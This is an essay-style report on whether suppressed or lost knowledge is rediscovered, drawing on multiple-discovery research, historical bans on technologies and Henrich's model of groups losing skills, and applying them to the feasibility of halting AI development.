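The case of Henry Cavendish comes close to a test of whether secret discoveries get made again. Many of the British scientist's discoveries remained unknown after his death, so the people who made them again could not have been copying him. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how Merton used these rediscoveries.

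Many of the other examples are less clear, because it is difficult to decide when two people have made the same discovery. For example, historians often say that several scientists discovered the conservation of energy at once, but the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought they had found various pieces of a theory that somebody later put together. Whitty (2014) quotes Kuhn in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* and suggests looking at individual theorems instead, which are easier to compare.

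Whitty finds striking coincidences among these. Takakazu Seki's work in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland, published posthumously in 1712 and 1713, both contained what are now called the Bernoulli numbers. Historians who have looked for a connection think there was none. But other co-discoverers had been reading the same papers or working in the same department. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently made advances on the gaps between prime numbers, both building on a breakthrough from 2005. Such cases show that an idea can soon occur to several people who share a source, but they are weaker evidence about people who have lost that source.

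Whitty also suggests that discoveries are less likely to be made twice if they require "big machinery", meaning long and difficult results that only a few specialists have mastered. A graph theory conjecture from 1977 was not proved until 1998, and the proof relied on such machinery and has appeared only in a doctoral thesis. Whitty thinks it very unlikely that somebody else would have proved it that year.

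In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles rather than relying on hand-picked examples. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had largely displaced the earlier work they cited most, so that later researchers cited the new paper instead. They counted papers that displaced the same earlier work as multiple discoveries. A few earlier works had many such successors, far more than would be expected if discoveries were independent events. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, although funding and infrastructure affect when and how breakthroughs happen.

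This method cannot measure how often isolated researchers would find the same thing, because it only groups papers that share a source. It also defines "the same" broadly. One of the paper's examples pairs Watson and Crick's model of DNA with Rosalind Franklin's work, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results.

A more basic problem with Merton's lists is that they count independent rediscoveries without counting all the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to count both. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in one database, about 2.9 per cent of proteins had independent discoverers. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that rivals beat them to about 2.5 per cent of their projects. For American patents, the rate of simultaneous invention was only about 0.02 per cent.

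Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 to 3 per cent, an idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being unpublished after 20 years. But important ideas attract more researchers, which raises *p*. If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance of an idea staying unpublished for 20 years falls to 12 per cent, and half of such ideas would reappear within seven years.

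The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, and *p* would vary in practice. But the calculation explains how Merton's lists can be so long when most papers have no double. The lists consist of famous discoveries, which many people were trying to make. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but did not look promising beforehand.

The Cold War supports this distinction to some extent. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades, and each side developed results the other lacked. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. But Soviet ideas did not obviously transform American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clancy suggests that the most important ones may have already reached American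 mathematicians, or that Americans had found them independently.

### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

The strongest recent version of Merton's argument is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argues that barriers can only delay the stream's arrival.

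One argument is that each technology depends on earlier ones and usually follows soon after them. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Engineers in Britain and Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and cities laid out in grids, though their populations had been separated for more than 10,000 years. By one estimate, enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

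They accept that countries can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but think efforts to block a technology with a large and immediate advantage will fail. Human cloning may be an exception, though they say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

Their examples have the same weakness as Merton's lists, because they leave out technologies that did not arrive on time. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. They had no suitable draught animals, but they could have made handcarts. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago adds that if supporters of the theory reply that the technology came eventually, no evidence could refute them.

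The GPT-4 example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on computing power having been the last missing prerequisite, and OpenAI had also spent years learning to train smaller models.

Other critics reply that small events and social conditions decide which technological paths people take. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but the technology changed Europe more than China, partly because European printers needed far fewer characters. These critics think many such differences would add up and send history in very different directions.

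The Petrov case shows that one person can affect whether a civilisation survives, but it does not show that a surviving civilisation would fail to invent something useful. The printing case supports both sides, because people in two places developed movable type, but at very different times and with very different effects. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks that policy can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will probably turn up in some form.

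Much of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that people would rediscover a forgotten method with the claim that they would do so soon. Merton's evidence and the cryptography cases make eventual rediscovery likely for any important idea that many people are looking for. They give much less support to the claim that rediscovery would be quick, since even a few years' delay could matter to people planning a halt. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers cause delay but present this as a minor point, even though the purpose of a halt is to cause delay.

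Merton warned against assuming that rediscovery is quick. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many researchers a problem needs. If funders cut the number of researchers working on a problem, Merton wrote, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". A halt would cut that number deliberately. If this lowered the yearly chance of finding some method from 10 per cent to 2, the typical wait would rise from under seven years to about 34, according to Clancy's formula. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much rediscovery could slow if fewer people were allowed to look.

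Believing that a technology is inevitable can also affect whether it gets built. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to build it before their rivals do. Governments that expected others to respect a halt would have less reason to race.

AI methods may be quicker to rediscover than public-key cryptography was. Ellis had to overcome a general belief that public-key cryptography was impossible, whereas anyone restarting AI would already know that AI works. They also wouldn't need to find the same tricks as their predecessors, only methods that worked well enough. Rival companies' replication of unpublished AI methods is therefore a closer comparison, at least while the field is active.

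In another respect, the cryptography cases make rediscovery look too easy. Cocks's secret fitted on a page and a mathematician could check it by hand, but some lessons from large training runs can be checked only on thousands of chips.

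## Attempts to suppress knowledge already public

GCHQ could keep public-key cryptography secret for a few years because nobody outside had thought of it yet. The basic methods of deep learning are already public, so a government that wanted people to forget them would have to suppress knowledge that outsiders already have. Governments have tried this with other technologies by banning publication, exports, emigration or use. One ban failed within months, while others lasted for generations.

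### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland said all the information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that the article revealed restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapon design "born secret", or classified from the start. Robert Warren, a federal judge, temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month.

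In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that some of the material was public but found that certain important concepts were not. He also thought that assembling public facts took skill, because the author had to recognise which ones mattered and make good guesses. He gave the example of Geoffrey Taylor, the British expert who had helped Los Alamos and who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

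Warren wanted to delay the spread of the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though he did not believe it would be enough to build the weapon, which also takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the United States first exploded one. When the defendants argued that other countries would get it eventually, he answered that a delay could still matter a great deal.

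The injunction did not keep the secret for long. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that letter too. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

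The government delayed one article by eight months and drew wide attention to its subject. Several people could piece together the same information from libraries, and the government would have had to silence all of them to suppress it. An AI method that many researchers could reconstruct from published papers would be just as hard to suppress. But Warren's point about industry also applies to AI, because building an AI system takes chips and skill as well as papers.

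### Encryption exports

After Diffie and Hellman published their paper in 1976, anyone could study public-key cryptography. The American government nevertheless classed encryption products as munitions until 1996, so companies needed a licence to export them. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that in 1994 officials refused most applications for software with keys longer than 40 bits. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a powerful computer could try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number. The web browser company Netscape offered its American customers 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

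The export rules treated knowledge and products differently. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked for permission to export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* with a floppy disk containing its code. The State Department allowed the book but restricted the disk, although anyone abroad could have typed in the same code from the book. Posting encryption software on the internet also counted as exporting it, and the Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after foreigners obtained his free program, PGP.

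Knowledge of encryption kept spreading, but export controls affected what people used. Large companies removed or weakened the encryption in the foreign versions of their software. Others could not afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weak one too. Netscape made both, but the strong version was so much trouble to download that most people, even in the United States, settled for the weak one.

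By the mid-1990s foreign companies were selling their own strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing business. One 1998 study projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in 1996, and in September 1999 it announced that it would end almost all limits on exporting retail encryption products.

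Barnett and colleagues say the attempt to control encryption collapsed within five years. That is roughly true of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 proposal for telephones with strong encryption and spare keys held by the government. But the export controls lasted 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. For much of that time they may have made little difference, because few ordinary people wanted encryption before they began shopping and banking online. The controls probably held back widespread use for a few years in the 1990s.

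Kehl and colleagues wrote their history to argue against new restrictions, and they quote a claim that the controls had no discernible effect on national security. But they also describe weak encryption in products around the world, as the government wanted. The government could achieve this because a few American companies made much of the software people used. The leading AI companies are also few, so a government could restrict their products more easily than the published methods.

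### Britain's machines and mechanics

Britain tried to keep both explicit and tacit knowledge at home by stopping machines and skilled people from leaving. In 1696 Parliament banned the export of stocking frames, which were machines for knitting stockings. From 1719 it also barred skilled workers from emigrating, and by the 1780s it had banned the export of textile machinery in general, including models and plans. Many mill owners and mechanics knew the designs, though the designs were not public in the way a scientific paper is.

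Customs officers could rarely tell a skilled mechanic from any other passenger unless he was carrying his tools. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, quotes a letter by Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with a set of cutlery tools. American officials asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England. He answered with a line of satirical verse blaming whoever demands an oath, and they liked it enough to write it down. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, did more damage to the policy. According to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, he and his sons were building cotton-spinning machines in Belgium from 1799.

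Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843. Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official record of that year's debate, shows why ministers gave up. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Officers could seize only some of the parts, which were worthless alone, so the owners could buy them back for a token sum and export them. In the House of Lords, the Earl of Dalhousie cited a witness who said he could export Edinburgh Castle this way.

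The ban had some effect, judging by the figures of the minister who proposed its repeal, although he called it useless in practice. Foreign manufacturers paid about 50 per cent more for machines than their British competitors when they still depended on smuggling, and 20 to 30 per cent more once Belgium had its own machine makers. After repeal, they would still have to pay for carriage and import duty, so they would save 5 to 10 per cent on each machine. Machinery made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods, so the goods would become only a quarter to half a per cent cheaper.

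The ministers wanted freer trade, so it suited them to describe the ban as hopeless. The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed the repeal, noticed that they were arguing both that the ban stopped nothing and that lifting it would greatly increase British sales. He thought the government could enforce it by requiring machine makers to report their customers. An opponent in the Commons wanted the makers to list every machine they made. Parliament tried neither measure, so the record does not show that a stricter ban would have failed. But it would not have affected the mechanics who had already left, and the minister himself said that foreign machine makers could do nothing without British artisans.

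Economic historians disagree about how much the ban slowed other countries. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the pseudonymous blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) discusses the economist Réka Juhász's suggestion that it may have obstructed the spread of technology to France. He or she is sceptical because the ban leaked and because New England's textile technology was arguably more advanced than Britain's. New England's progress is good evidence that the ban could not permanently hold back a determined country, though the region might have started sooner without it.

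The ban also encouraged foreigners to learn to make machines, and Britain lost some of the trade as well as its control of the knowledge. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machines in 1834 and an average of £146,000 a year in the five years before Britain repealed the ban.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that mastered a technology and then gave it up. In 1543 Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima. Its lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese government ministry MLIT. Guns soon became important in Japan's civil wars.

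Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the later history famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In Perrin's account, which Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised, Japanese weapons were arguably better than European ones by 1575. After 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until Commodore Perry's American fleet arrived. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology.

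Enomoto notes that most English-language writing on the subject relies heavily on Perrin's book. The story has spread widely. For example, *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes a "250-year" Tokugawa firearms ban in its list of restrained technologies.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, tightly restricted the making and ownership of guns but did not ban them outright, and gunsmiths went on supplying guns. Research building on the work of the historian Tsukamoto Manabu has found that guns were surprisingly common in villages. Farmers used them to scare off or kill animals that damaged crops, and for much of the period people regarded them as farm tools. From the 1840s, as people grew anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly groups, they began to see guns as weapons again.

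The Japanese never forgot how to make or fire guns, but they used them far less in fighting and had little reason to improve them. This was largely because the shoguns had ended the civil wars and limited contact with foreigners, leaving no enemy to arm against. *A giant step back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that events in a peaceful, closed, feudal country could support Perrin's conclusion about technology in general.

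That objection is fair, but the case still shows that a government can restrict a useful weapon for two centuries without destroying the knowledge behind it. The restraint depended on a lack of rivals, whereas a halt on AI would have to begin while companies and countries were competing.

### Technologies that people chose not to use

People sometimes leave a valuable technology unused even though knowledge of it is public. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which concern about risks or ethics outweighed a strong incentive to pursue a technology. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three, and the group drew lessons from them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

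One case was geoengineering, which includes proposals to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the necessary research. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the first proposal to 1974 and the end of the scientific taboo to 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Researchers were evidently able to resume after decades of restraint, though writing papers is much easier than carrying out experiments in the atmosphere.

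Limits on use can also slow learning, as happened with nuclear power. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction, much as experience cut labour costs in the Liberty shipyards. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Plants stayed expensive, which further discouraged people from building them.

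The third case was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but ethics boards rarely approve them. AI Impacts points out that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they have reason to be cautious.

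These examples may exaggerate how well people resist temptation. A vaccine maker cannot collect the full value of the lives it saves, and nobody would capture all the benefits of a cooler climate. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its findings. It expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily, so they would be more tempted.

Human reproductive cloning is perhaps the best example of a practice that was prevented before anyone began it. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of one of the animal's cells, then implant the embryo in a surrogate mother. Scottish researchers used this method to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996 and published it the next year. Other laboratories have since cloned many kinds of mammal. But many countries have outlawed cloning a human baby, and nobody has credibly shown that they have done it.

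Barnett and colleagues object that cloning offers no quick advantage. AI, by contrast, could make a company or an army more effective almost at once. Barnett and colleagues also point out that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation, which they think is too short a test.

Governments have not raced to clone people because cloning offers no quick advantage, but others might have tried for different reasons. A childless couple might want a cloned baby, and a scientist might want to be the first to produce one. Laws and professional norms have apparently been enough to deter such people for about three decades, and Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that the world stopped human cloning. Many supporters of a halt on AI would be satisfied if it lasted as long, even if it was not permanent.

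Medical danger must also have helped deter human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk so many failed pregnancies, or the birth of a sick child, even if the law allowed it. AI developers face no comparable obstacle, because a failed training run mostly costs money. Maas also observes that past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development and had no profitable uses until the end, whereas AI developers can sell each improved model along the way.

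Cheating may be harder to detect in AI too. AI Impacts notes that anyone building a nuclear reactor in the United States would soon attract attention, but a data centre training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine. But a law can change behaviour without perfect enforcement. Maas reports that people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

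### Erasing knowledge and stopping its use

Authorities have sometimes suppressed the use of a technology for long periods, but it is hard to find a case in which one erased knowledge that many people had already copied. A clear example would be a well-recorded method that a government set out to destroy and that people later had to reinvent. None of the losses described earlier qualifies. The Byzantines never let their recipe for Greek fire circulate, and builders stopped using Roman concrete without anyone forbidding it. Medieval Middle Eastern block printing comes closer, but there is no evidence here that anyone tried to suppress it.

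A few famous cases cannot prove that such erasure never happens. A government that succeeded completely would leave few records of what it erased or of the erasure, so such cases may be among Maas's "dark matter" losses. This possibility is more serious for knowledge kept in manuscripts than for deep learning, because a censor today would have to find every copy on private computers in many countries.

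A ban on practising a technology can make it harder to revive even if the papers survive, because the tacit knowledge can decay. Whether this happens depends on what work people are still allowed to do. Japanese gunsmiths kept their trade because the shoguns remained customers. Scientists who clone animals still practise most of the steps needed to clone a person, so a country that repealed its law against human cloning tomorrow could recruit people with decades of relevant experience.

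## Models and experiments on how groups lose skills

A skill can fade while everyone who knows it still practises it, if too few people learn it from them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), calculating a critical group size below which a skill gets worse from one generation to the next. If the model applied to AI, it would suggest how small the field could get before its know-how began to disappear.

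### Henrich's model

Suppose N people make fishing nets, some better than others. In the next generation, every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short because they misread what the expert is doing or forget a step. A few surpass the expert through luck or a successful experiment.

Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α, is how far a typical copy falls short of the expert, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The second, β, is how widely the copies vary. A large β helps the group because more variation makes an exceptional learner more likely.

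Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good performers. Two results follow from the shape of this curve:

- The best of N people exceeds the average person by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- The average copy falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. This is slightly less than α because a few very good copies pull the average up.

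Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the change over one generation:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The group keeps its skill only if this is zero or more. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the critical group size:

critical N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 8, the critical size is e^7.423, or about 1,700 people. With β at 1 and α at 8, a group of 4,000 gains about 0.9 units of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 loses about 0.5. The critical size is about 620 people for an easier skill, with α/β at 7, and about 4,550 for a harder one, with α/β at 9. A shrinking group can therefore lose its most difficult skills while still improving its simple ones.

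Because of the logarithm, halving a group lowers its change in skill per generation by the same amount, about 0.7β, whether the group falls from 100,000 to 50,000 or from 1,000 to 500. A group far above the critical size can lose most of its members before the skill starts to decline.

### The Tasmanian evidence

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut them off, eventually by 200 kilometres of water. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the other side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets.

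The Tasmanians seem to have once had more. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished altogether. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago. By one estimate, fish had earlier supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat. One critic thinks the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Meanwhile, their stone tools got slightly better, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

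About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and older people, assumes men and women learned different crafts, and estimates 800 to 1,000 learners for each skill. That is below the critical size for a skill with α/β of 8, but nobody had measured α or β for any Tasmanian craft.

Some archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians gave up these tools because they did not need them in a cold maritime climate. Henrich answers by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived somewhere even colder and ate similar food. The Fuegians had nets, barbed spears, sewn canoes and bows. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians also outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

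Pacific islanders lost useful skills too. The first settlers of the remote Torres Islands must have arrived in seagoing canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only bamboo rafts too flimsy for fishing. They had the raw materials for better boats and good reason to want them, so it is hard to believe that they had stopped caring, as Fortier-Dubois suggests the Tasmanians did. People on the nearby Banks Islands also lost canoe-making, but had partly relearned it by the mid-nineteenth century.

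### Objections and replies

Soon after the model appeared, the anthropologist Dwight Read challenged it in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*. Read (2012) later argued that neither the Tasmanian record nor data on fishing in Oceania support it. Read and Andersson, in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, add that the model works only if the best people are implausibly skilled. The worked example shows why they might think so, since the best of 1,700 people would be almost six standard deviations above the average, compared with between three and four on an ordinary bell curve.

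The most detailed critique came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only things the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long afterwards, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, shell necklaces and bark canoes, which are harder. If so, the Tasmanians did not lose their most difficult skills first.

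Part of this dispute is about how to describe the same objects. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming. Henrich also thinks the Tasmanians used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so a simple bone point may have been part of a more complicated craft. There is too little archaeological evidence to settle this.

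Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert. Their simulations show that group size would make no difference if people copied only their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn from their parents first and later copy anyone who is clearly better. For example, the Aka of central Africa report learning most skills from a parent, yet young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters.

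The field evidence favours Henrich here, but his equation understates the problem. In the original paper, he calculated that copying parents part of the time slows the gains and losses without changing the critical size. That result assumes children copy their parents without any loss of skill. If they made the same errors as other learners and copied the best person only half the time, the critical size in the worked example would rise from 1,700 to about 2.8 million. The model is much better evidence that small groups are at risk than for any particular critical size.

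Another objection is that people can respond to a loss of talent by practising more or by accepting slightly worse results. A village whose nets catch 90 fish instead of 100 can keep using them. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools become useless if people forget how to make one part, such as the string of a bow.

Tests of the model on real societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and six found no link between population and complexity. Several found that people had more elaborate tools where the environment was riskier. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted everyone in a named group, but that the theory depends on how many people share ideas, including with their neighbours. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute because researchers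 can seldom measure that number.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 groups of farmers and herders in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* and found that larger groups did have more tools and more complex ones. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that larger societies may do better because they have specialists, who get more practice at a single craft. If that is right, a few full-time experts could sustain a skill that a larger number of part-timers would lose.

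### Laboratory tests

Experiments avoid having to count ancient populations, because researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net and then drew one in a computer game, which scored how much food it would catch. The students played 15 rounds, and after each they could see their teammates' designs and scores. In the groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were at least as good as those in the video.

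The net was the harder task, but it could earn more. By the last round some groups had given it up, and smaller groups were more likely to do so:

| Group size | Number of groups | Groups drawing only arrowheads | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last column shows what would happen if each student had an 80 per cent chance of drawing an arrowhead, whatever the size of the group. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex (2014) responded in *Derex et al. reply*, estimating the 80 per cent figure and showing that the results were close to what it predicts. Individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to draw nets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

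So the larger groups kept the harder skill mainly because, among 16 people, somebody was likely to stick with it. This mechanism is simpler than Henrich's and applies more easily to a scattered profession, because a skill survives as long as one person keeps it up and others can learn from that person.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers instead. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes how they set up chains in which each "generation" of newcomers learned from the one before. In some chains, each generation was a single newcomer who learned from one person, and in others it was five newcomers who could learn from five. In an image-editing experiment, people with five teachers steadily improved over ten generations, while those with one did not. In the other experiment, the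 first generation were trained experts at tying complicated knots. Skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster with one teacher.

The knot experiment is the closest laboratory equivalent to a field losing its experts, and skill declined even with five teachers. However, the learners had only a short time with each task and no reason to care about knots.

Having more people to learn from does not always improve a skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had people make paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when people saw one predecessor's work, possibly because those who saw more had too much to remember. Even that improvement was no greater than the improvement people made by practising alone.

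Contact with an expert seems to matter most for the hardest tasks. In *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) gave some people a finished knot to study and let others work with someone who knew how to tie it. The expert's help was more useful than the finished knot only for the most complex knots.

### Writing, machines and working things out

In Henrich's model, people can learn only from the generation just before them. Writing removes that limit, because a reader can learn from the best practitioner who ever published. If one generation learns poorly, much less is lost, because the next can go back to the book. But a book cannot contain what its author never knew, such as why Fogbank worked.

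Machines and software can store the procedure. Someone who runs a tested training program does not have to copy the skill of the person who wrote it, so α becomes much smaller. If that reduced α/β from 8 to 4, the critical group size would fall from about 1,700 to about 31. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has estimated α and β for AI engineering. This reduction lasts only as long as people can run and repair the machines.

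The model also gives little weight to people working things out for themselves. Henrich argues that foragers have usually already adopted the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, so only the difficult ones remain. An engineer with a theory and good measurements can do more. The Fogbank team found the missing impurity, and people in Tonga started to reconstruct a lost weaving technique from a tattered museum specimen. Captain Cook's expedition had admired the weave, but the islanders lost the technique some time after Europeans arrived.

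An experiment with 570 people suggests that individuals can do well if they have enough time. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), asked them to combine things to make new inventions. Some worked alone and others in groups or chains, with the same total time. People who worked alone in four sessions on separate days did best. One reason may be that they remembered their own failures, whereas newcomers to a chain could see only part of what earlier people had tried.

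### If civilisation collapsed

The most extreme way to lose AI know-how would be a collapse of civilisation that left few specialists alive. Suppose 100,000 people could train a large model, and a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of them at random. The remaining 1,000 would be too few to sustain a skill with α/β of 8. They would also be scattered, and Henrich's N includes only people who can learn from one another. If they lived in 100 isolated towns, N would be about ten in each town.

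The skill would probably disappear sooner than the model predicts. Henrich's net-makers keep making nets, but the surviving engineers would have no working data centres and would spend their time growing food. With nothing to practise on, they would have little to show an apprentice. Everything they had not written down could be lost within two generations.

Researchers who study recovery from collapse are fairly optimistic about knowledge in general. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even if a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people. About 80 million would remain, with libraries, buildings and machines to learn from. MacAskill worries more that earlier generations have burned much of the easily reached coal. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), also thinks recovery is likely, partly because people in several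 parts of the world developed farming and cities independently.

These arguments are stronger for basic science and farming than for a specialised craft. Books can also be lost, and *Technically Lost* reports that perhaps 98 to 99 per cent of ancient Greek and Roman literature has vanished. Modern textbooks exist in far more copies, many on paper, but code and model weights are mostly stored on devices that need electricity and eventually fail. Survivors would be more likely to find an explanation of how neural networks learn than a program they could run.

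But they could not use either until they had rebuilt a power grid and a chip industry, which would require many physicists, engineers and programmers. By then, plenty of people could again learn from an old textbook on neural networks and run their own experiments. The loss of AI skills after a collapse would therefore probably add little to the delay, because rebuilding the industry would take much longer than relearning them.

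## Where deep learning know-how is kept and what it takes to rebuild it

Henrich's net-makers knew their craft from practice and taught it by demonstration, while AI developers keep their know-how in papers, public code, downloadable weights and private company records as well as in their own heads. Some AI models can also do part of the work of training other models, so anyone can now copy some of this know-how onto a disk and use it.

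### Papers, code and weights

The published literature is very large. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. Printed textbooks explain the basic methods and can be read without a computer.

Public code is plentiful too. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, held over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, according to Stanford University figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Most of these would not help someone rebuild a large model, but a few would be very useful. TorchTitan, for example, can train models on several thousand chips at once. Megatron-LM, which many developers use for large training runs, has 149,000 lines of code, but a rebuilder might not need to understand them all. *PithTrain* (2026) introduces a much more compact program that trains about as fast as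 the standard ones.

Hugging Face runs the main library of downloadable models. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026), its public model collections grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, and its datasets from 711,000 to one million. The models are less varied than their number suggests. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies only about 1,500 mainline open language models, and many of the others are modified versions of these.

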